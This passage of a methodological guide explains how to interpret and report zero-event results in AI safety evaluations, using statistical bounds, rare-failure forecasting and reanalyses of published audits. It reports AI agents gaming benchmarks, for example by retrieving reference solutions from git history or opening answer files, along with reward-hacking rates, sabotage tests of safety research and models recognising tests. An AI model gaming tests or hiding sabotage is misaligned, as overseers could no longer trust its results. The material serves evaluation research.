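Even with a justified 99%, the team would not know whether the agent or the setup is responsible for the zero count. As in *Analysis of zero inflated dichotomous variables from a Bayesian perspective*, the likelihood depends only on the product of the eligible share and the gaming rate. If the team initially gave each explanation 25%, each would rise to 49.5% after 100 clean runs. Only the checks for a structural null could distinguish between them.

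A rate of exactly zero is also more plausible for a setup than for a language model, which chooses its words at random from a distribution that rarely rules any out completely. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five open models 313 undisguised harmful requests. When Olmo-3-7B always chose its most probable next word, it gave a harmful response to 0.3% of the requests. With 10,000 random responses per request, it gave at least one harmful response to 17.9%. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figure rose from 1.6% to 74.0%. Some of the responses counted as harmful may be false alarms, since a judge that wrongly flagged one harmless response in 10,000 would flag 63% of requests at least once. But a judge with that error rate would also have flagged far more than 17.9% of Olmo's requests.

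### From the test to a million uses

An upper bound of 0.1% on the true rate allows an average of up to 1,000 events in a million uses. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) also multiplies the failure rate by the number of queries, and assumes that queries are independent and conditions are fixed. The average holds even if queries are not independent, as long as the rate stays the same. But if failures cluster, there may be none one month and thousands the next.

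A one-sided bound of 0.1% requires 2,995 clean trials. Under a uniform prior, the probability that the next million uses are also clean is then 0.3%. If the team instead starts with even odds that gaming cannot occur, the same trials raise it to 99.97%. The difference comes almost entirely from the prior, because a few thousand trials provide little direct information about a million uses.

Both calculations assume that the test resembles deployment. Kaur points out that without this assumption, a zero count puts no upper limit on the rate of harm in deployment, since all the harm could come from requests that the test rarely or never includes. In a comparison with 9,089 real user queries, prompts in two popular safety benchmarks were at least three times as similar to one another as to those queries. The queries represent ordinary use, so the benchmarks may be closer to what attackers send.

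*Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, 2026) proves limits on what finite tests can establish. Random sampling supports a claim about a model's average failure rate on the tested distribution, regardless of the model's internals. If a model will work in m unrelated environments, the number of samples needed in the worst case grows in proportion to m. If the environments overlap, one set of samples can be reweighted and used for several of them, and the number needed depends mainly on how much they overlap.

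No comparable guarantee exists for the claim that a model never fails. The proof by Wu and colleagues compares a program that never fails with one that fails on a single block of consecutive inputs at a random position. Suppose there are about 1.1 trillion possible inputs and the evaluator tries a million. If the block contains 270,000 inputs, the evaluator will miss it at least three times in four, and the two programs will look identical. The proof covers only simple logical circuits. Wu and colleagues expect a similar result for neural networks but do not prove it.

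This is consistent with the earlier bounds, because 270,000 failures among 1.1 trillion inputs is a rate of about one in four million. Random users would seldom encounter a failure, but an attacker who found the block could cause one every time.

### Forecasting events too rare to observe

A zero count doesn't distinguish a run that almost went wrong from one that was never close. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) recover some of this lost information by estimating each query's elicitation probability, the probability that one response to it shows the behaviour. They convert each probability p to a score, −log(−log p). Among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score is often close to linear in that score. They fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it to predict how likely the worst query in a much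 larger deployment is to elicit the behaviour.

They tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the worst of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual probability 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so if that average and the 72% cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Of the forecasts that used 900 queries to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten.

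Jones and colleagues extrapolated by at most three orders of magnitude and always drew the evaluation and deployment queries from the same source. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, identify two conditions for an accurate forecast: the scores must continue along the line, and the evaluation must include the kinds of input that cause the worst failures. In their test on real user prompts marked as toxic, the forecast was too low for all eleven models. A forecast can fail even over a short extrapolation. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, they used 250 prompts to forecast the worst of 2,050, about eight times as many, and the forecast was 1.8 orders of magnitude too low.

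Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model itself to make its worst failures easier to forecast. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, this training reduced the squared error of the forecasts by a factor of about 60. On the toxic prompts, a version of the method designed to change the model as little as possible reduced the error by a median factor of 3.3.

Other methods make rare failures more common during testing and then correct for having done so. Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They alter a model's internal activations to make it less safe, sample k responses from the altered version, and calculate

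estimated rate = (1/k) × Σ [P(response, original)/P(response, altered)] × h

where h is 1 for a harmful response and 0 otherwise. A harmful response that the altered model produces 100 times as readily as the original therefore counts as one hundredth of an event. The estimates matched those from ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The method could estimate rates of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples, whereas ordinary sampling would find nothing in 500 responses 95% of the time.

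Importance sampling requires access to the model's weights and an altered version of the model that fails in the same ways as the original. If the altered version rarely produces one kind of failure, the estimate will usually be too low. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample only from the original model and repeatedly shift the sampling towards partial responses that seem likely to end in the rare event. They report more efficient and reliable estimates than with ordinary sampling. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) suggests combining such methods with forecasting, using its estimates of elicitation probabilities as inputs to the forecasts of Jones and colleagues.

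A team whose counts are all zero cannot forecast from them, because fitting the line requires scores that differ. When fewer than ten queries had produced the behaviour after 100 responses per query, Jones and colleagues increased the number to 500. The invented team could instead record the probability that its agent assigns to the command that opens the answer file, which can be informative even if the agent never issues the command. It would have to use eligible tasks. Scores from tasks that the agent can easily solve honestly would fail the second of Schwarzer and Niekum's conditions, because the inputs most likely to cause gaming would be missing.

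## Writing up the null result

Published safety results often leave out information readers need to interpret a zero. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks and found that 79% use a pass–fail proportion as their main or only measure, typically without a confidence interval. While 94% acknowledge uncertainty, they usually do so in a disclaimer, and only 34% state which risks they leave out. A disclaimer such as "No test can guarantee safety" doesn't help readers calculate how large the risk could be. It is equally true of no events in 20 trials, where the exact two-sided upper bound is 16.8%, and no events in 2,000, where it is 0.18%.

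### What to report

| Item | What to state | Why readers need it |
|---|---|---|
| Event and count | What counts as a gaming event, with attempts and successes listed separately | A zero for successful gaming can hide many attempts |
| Trials | What one trial is, how many there were, and how many distinct tasks they came from | Repeated runs of one task carry less information than runs of new tasks |
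| Interval | Method, confidence level, and whether it is one-sided or two-sided | "95%" alone can refer to two different bounds |
| Effect floor | The floor, the reason for it, and the date the team fixed it | A team can always find a floor that its finished study passes |
| Eligible trials | Their number, and the checks that established it | The bound on gaming when there is an occasion depends on this number |
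| Positive control | What the team ran, and how many events the judge flagged | A broken test also produces a zero |
| Detector sensitivity | How many known events the judge caught, out of how many, and where they came from | Missed events raise the bound |
| Exclusions | Every crashed or excluded run, and when the team wrote the rule | Removing one run can turn one event into none |
| Population | Model version, prompts, tools, source of the tasks, and whether the model trained on similar tests | The bound covers only trials like these |

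If the team did not measure an item, it should write "not measured", so that readers can assume the worst case.

A low average rate shows why the number of distinct tasks matters. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives each model's reward-hacking rate as the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. According to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*, the lowest rate was 0.8%, for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and the highest was 62.8%, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The high rates serve as a positive control. But a model could average 0.8% by cheating in 0.8% of runs of every scenario or in 20% of runs of just one, and telling these apart requires counts for each scenario.

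### Model sentences

These sentences use the invented team's numbers.

- **Informative null:** "The agent gamed none of 373 eligible runs. After correction for a judge that catches 80% of gaming, the one-sided 95% upper bound is just under 1%, the floor we registered before the study. The result covers hard tasks with a visible answer file."
- **Underpowered null:** "The agent gamed none of 12 eligible runs. The two-sided 95% upper bound is 26.5%, far above our floor of 1%, so we cannot tell whether the rate is acceptable. We would need 373 clean eligible runs."
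- **Structural null:** "We tested 400 tasks across 20 settings and found none that the agent both failed honestly and could game when told to. The one-sided 95% upper bound on the average share of such tasks is 0.75%. We do not know how often the agent would game a task of that kind."

Each version opens with the number of eligible runs or a description of the search for them, because an abstract or a news report may include only the first sentence. If the underpowered version began "The agent gamed none of 200 runs", that sentence alone would sound like good news.

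### Common misstatements

"The model does not game" means that the rate of gaming is exactly zero in every setting, which no finite count can support. An accurate alternative is "We observed no gaming in 200 runs of these tasks."

"0%" is correct as an observed rate, but readers tend to take it as the true one. Yu and colleagues recommend terms such as "empirical rate" or "observed frequency" instead of "probability". A report of a zero should also give the count and the upper bound, as in "0 of 200 (95% upper bound 1.8%)". Adding a decimal place makes the problem worse because it implies more precision. The news site Transformer describes a bar graph in which OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra a score of 0.0% on a test that tempted it to cheat on hard problems. Establishing a true rate below 0.05%, which a reader might infer from 0.0%, takes 5,990 trials without a failure at one-sided 95% confidence.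 In a change log dated six days after publication, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) adds that the "absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". This caution should appear next to the 0.0%, since people often copy a graph without the document around it.

Yu and colleagues suggest that developers multiply benchmark failure rates by a safety margin before applying them to deployment, as engineers do. When the observed rate is 0%, the margin has to multiply the upper bound instead, because ten times 0% is still 0%. A tenfold margin turns the team's upper bound of 1.8% into 18%.

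A team that writes "There was no significant difference, so the two models are equal" makes the error that Altman and Bland described. If the team had registered a margin of 2 percentage points and found no events in 100 trials of each model, it could instead write: "Neither model gamed any of its 100 runs. The 95% interval for the difference is −3.7 to 3.7 points, which is too wide to establish equivalence within our margin of 2 points."

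"There is a 95% probability that the rate is below 1.8%" is a statement of belief, so the team has to name its prior.

### The invented study as a results paragraph

The team can now report its 200 runs:

> We ran the agent once on each of 200 tasks, with the expected answers in a file that it could open. We defined gaming as submitting work based on those answers, and the judge flagged none (0 of 200 runs, exact two-sided 95% upper bound 1.8%). Only 12 runs were eligible, meaning that the agent found the file and failed the same task after we removed it. The upper bound for those 12 is 26.5%. The judge caught 24 of 30 runs known to contain gaming. Dividing by the lower limit of its sensitivity, 63%, raises the two bounds to 2.9% and 42%. As a positive control, we told the agent to use the file. It did so on 190 tasks, and the judge flagged gaming among them. No run crashed, and we excluded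 none. We had not fixed an effect floor before the study. For the next study we have registered a floor of 1% of eligible runs, and by that standard this null is underpowered. The results apply to this version of the agent and to tasks like these. We did not check whether the agent recognised that it was being tested.

### Rewriting a published zero

In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) audited 3,810 passing runs on five agent benchmarks for passes the agent had not earned. They did the audit for Scale AI, which builds several such benchmarks. A confirmed violation required evidence showing how the agent cheated, that it did so knowingly, and that the cheating affected, or was meant to affect, its grade. An AI judge read every run, a second judge challenged the verdict, and a further model settled disagreements.

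On SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of work on large software projects, GPT-5.6 Sol had confirmed violations on 71 of 104 passed tasks, and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, had none on 96 passed tasks. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests command-line work, the counts were 10 of 78 for Sol and 0 of 68 for Astra. Luo and colleagues report Wilson intervals. The upper bounds for Astra's two zero counts are 3.84/(96 + 3.84), or 3.8%, on SWE-bench Pro and 3.84/(68 + 3.84), or 5.3%, on Terminal-Bench 2.1.

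Sampling error cannot explain the drop on SWE-bench Pro. If Astra had still cheated on 68% of tasks, the probability of 96 clean passes would be about 10⁻⁴⁸. That figure assumes the tasks are independent, but tasks from the same software project may not be. Even if the 96 tasks carried only as much information as 10 independent ones, the probability would be about 1 in 100,000.

The choice of tasks cannot explain it either, although the denominators differ. The audit judged only runs that passed, so when a model stops cheating and fails a task it used to pass, that task leaves the denominator. For example, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had violations on 36 of 49 tasks, and Fable 5.1 on 4 of 36. Fable 5 had cheated on 12 of the 13 tasks that dropped out, so its rate on the remaining 36 was 66.7% instead of 73.5%. This selection accounts for about 7 points of the 62-point fall. Astra passed eight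 fewer tasks than Sol. Even if Sol had cheated on all eight, it would still have cheated on 63 of the 96 that Astra passed.

The evidence is weaker on Terminal-Bench. Sol had cheated on four of the ten tasks that dropped out. That leaves Sol with six violations on the 68 tasks that both models passed, and Astra with none. If each of those six violations had been equally likely to come from either model, all six would come from the same model about 3% of the time.

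A structural cause remains possible on both benchmarks. Most of the violations that disappeared involved agents finding reference solutions, often in a project's git history. Violations of this kind fell from 84 for Sol to 1 for Astra across the five benchmarks. Luo and colleagues did not hold access to git history or the network constant between models, so Astra may have declined to look up the solutions, or its environment may no longer have contained them. They write of the decline, "We do not attribute it to better alignment", and name a configuration change as a possible contributing cause.

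The audit also excluded the eight tasks Astra failed, where it had the most reason to cheat. If its 96 passes were honest, it could solve those tasks without cheating, but on the other eight, cheating would have changed the result. Astra earned no passes by cheating on those eight, but zero in eight gives an exact upper bound of 36.9%, and even that assumes the solutions were within reach. Nobody judged whether it tried to cheat on them. The full task set may also be unrepresentative. The paper describes it as a stratified sample of the benchmark's 731 public tasks, yet Sol and the older GPT-5.1 Codex each passed all 104, which suggests that the sample contained only tasks those models had passed.

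The judges' sensitivity is uncertain too. Two of the paper's authors independently labelled 39 runs and agreed on 31 when they had to separate violations from other unearned passes. The AI judges matched all 31, but the paper does not state how many of these were violations. If ten were, the Wilson lower limit on sensitivity would be 72%, and the 3.8% bound would rise to 5.3%. This check excludes the eight runs on which the two authors disagreed, which are probably the harder ones. The judges also classed four of Astra's 96 passes as unearned but without enough evidence of cheating. If all four were violations, the upper bound would be 10.2%.

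Sol's 71 violations are a good positive control for the judges and the original tasks, but not for the environment in which Astra ran. The data support this statement:

> GPT-6 Astra passed 96 of 104 SWE-bench Pro tasks, and none of those passes had a confirmed violation (95% Wilson upper bound 3.8%, before correction for missed cases). GPT-5.6 Sol had violations on at least 63 of the same 96 tasks. Access to git history and the network may have differed between the models, so the drop in violations could reflect a change in the model, its environment, or both.

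Luo and colleagues already have a method that could narrow this down. To test a repaired task, they replay the commands an agent used to cheat and check whether they still retrieve the solution. Replaying Sol's commands in Astra's recorded environments would give a minimum count of tasks on which the exploit was available. If the commands worked on 60 of the 96 tasks, Astra's zero count on those 60 would have a Wilson upper bound of 6.0%. If they worked on none, the zero would be weak evidence about Astra's inclinations.

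### A zero from a government institute

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models sabotage AI safety research. Four models worked as research assistants in a simulated AI company, while another model played the users and made up the output of the assistants' tools. The UK AI Security Institute found no sabotage by Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 or a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5.

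| Item | In the institute's report |
|---|---|
| Event and count | No confirmed sabotage. An AI grader flagged a small share of runs, and people who reviewed a subset of them found only false alarms |
| Trials | The text gives no number. One run can have several branches, because the simulating model can go back and try another approach |
| Interval | None stated for the zero |
| Effect floor | None stated |
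| Eligible trials | Not counted. Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 often refused the work |
| Positive control | None described for sabotage |
| Detector sensitivity | Unknown, because there were no confirmed cases to tune the grader on |
| Exclusions | A run counts as flagged if any of its branches is, so going back does not erase an event |
| Population | Clearly limited to these scenarios, with a warning that a model might sabotage only when confident of escaping notice |

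Readers need the number of trials to calculate any bound, and they must first subtract the refusals, since a model that openly declines a task has not had the chance to sabotage it in secret. If a model had refused half of 200 runs, the Wilson bound would rise from 1.9% to 3.7%.

Reviewing flagged runs removes false alarms, but it cannot find sabotage that the grader missed, and flagged runs that nobody read may still be sabotage. The institute could have instructed a model to sabotage some tasks subtly and mixed those transcripts with the others. The share that the grader caught would estimate its sensitivity, at least for sabotage of that kind.

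The report is more thorough about test recognition. With its reasoning switched on, the early Opus 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 17.1% of cases and Sonnet 4.5 in 36.3%. GPT-5 never mentioned it, but Souly and colleagues point out that they had no access to its reasoning and so could see less of what it might have noticed. This second zero may therefore be due to the detection method.

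The institute summarises its results as "initial evidence" against a tendency to sabotage in the early Opus 4.5, which is fair. A fuller version of the sentence would be:

> We ran each model N times. The model refused in R of those runs, and an AI grader flagged F of them for sabotage. Reviewers judged every flagged run they read to be a false alarm. We did not measure how much sabotage the grader misses, so we cannot give an upper bound on the sabotage rate.

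Filling in N, R and F would require no new experiments.

### Publishing a structural null for reuse

A team that has searched 20 settings and found no eligible task has results that others can use, but only if it publishes more than the conclusion. The most useful record has one row for every task at every setting, with these fields:

- the difficulty, the visibility of the exploit, and the incentive
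- honest attempts and passes with the exploit removed
- attempts and successes when told to use the exploit
- whether the agent came across the exploit without being told
- whether the judge flagged the ordinary run

With the full rows instead of averages for each setting, another team can apply a different definition of eligibility, such as one that includes tasks the agent can solve honestly but could finish faster by cheating.

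The team should also release the environment, including the container image, the network rules and the state of any git history. Yu and colleagues recommend recording the model's access point and date, its settings, the random seeds, and the exact prompts and judge version. If the team claims that an exploit was unavailable, it should explain how it checked. Luo and colleagues repaired one task so that the recorded git command no longer worked, but a readable copy of the hidden test remained elsewhere in the image, and one of seven fresh attempts found it. At that rate, another seven attempts would all miss it about a third of the time.

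Other teams also need to know whether anyone has solved a task honestly. Luo and colleagues blocked network access in a task that asks for a digital model of an industrial robot. In nine fresh attempts, none reached the reference answer and one passed honestly, though the exact upper bound for zero in nine is 34%. When a repair leaves no honest pass, they label the task "structurally sealed but not yet validated for reuse". A task with no known honest solution can still represent the impossible extreme in a sweep if its record includes that label.

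If a team publishes its tasks, developers may train later models on them. Gray Swan keeps its test items private for this reason. A team can instead publish the settings, the results for every row and the task-generating code, and share the original tasks on request. Another team could then produce new tasks of the same kind and check that honest pass rates are similar before comparing results.

Some of this information has no standard place yet. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) describes a system for organising what developers have published about their evaluations. Its designers plan to link it to systems for preregistration and audit records once those exist. The cards do not include a judgement of whether a score is adequate for a safety threshold, so the team has to state and justify the effect floor in its own report.

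The release should name the model version and the date beside the conclusion. It should also mark which tasks to run first on the next version, such as those the agent solved honestly in only half of its attempts, or those where it found the exploit but made a mistake using it.
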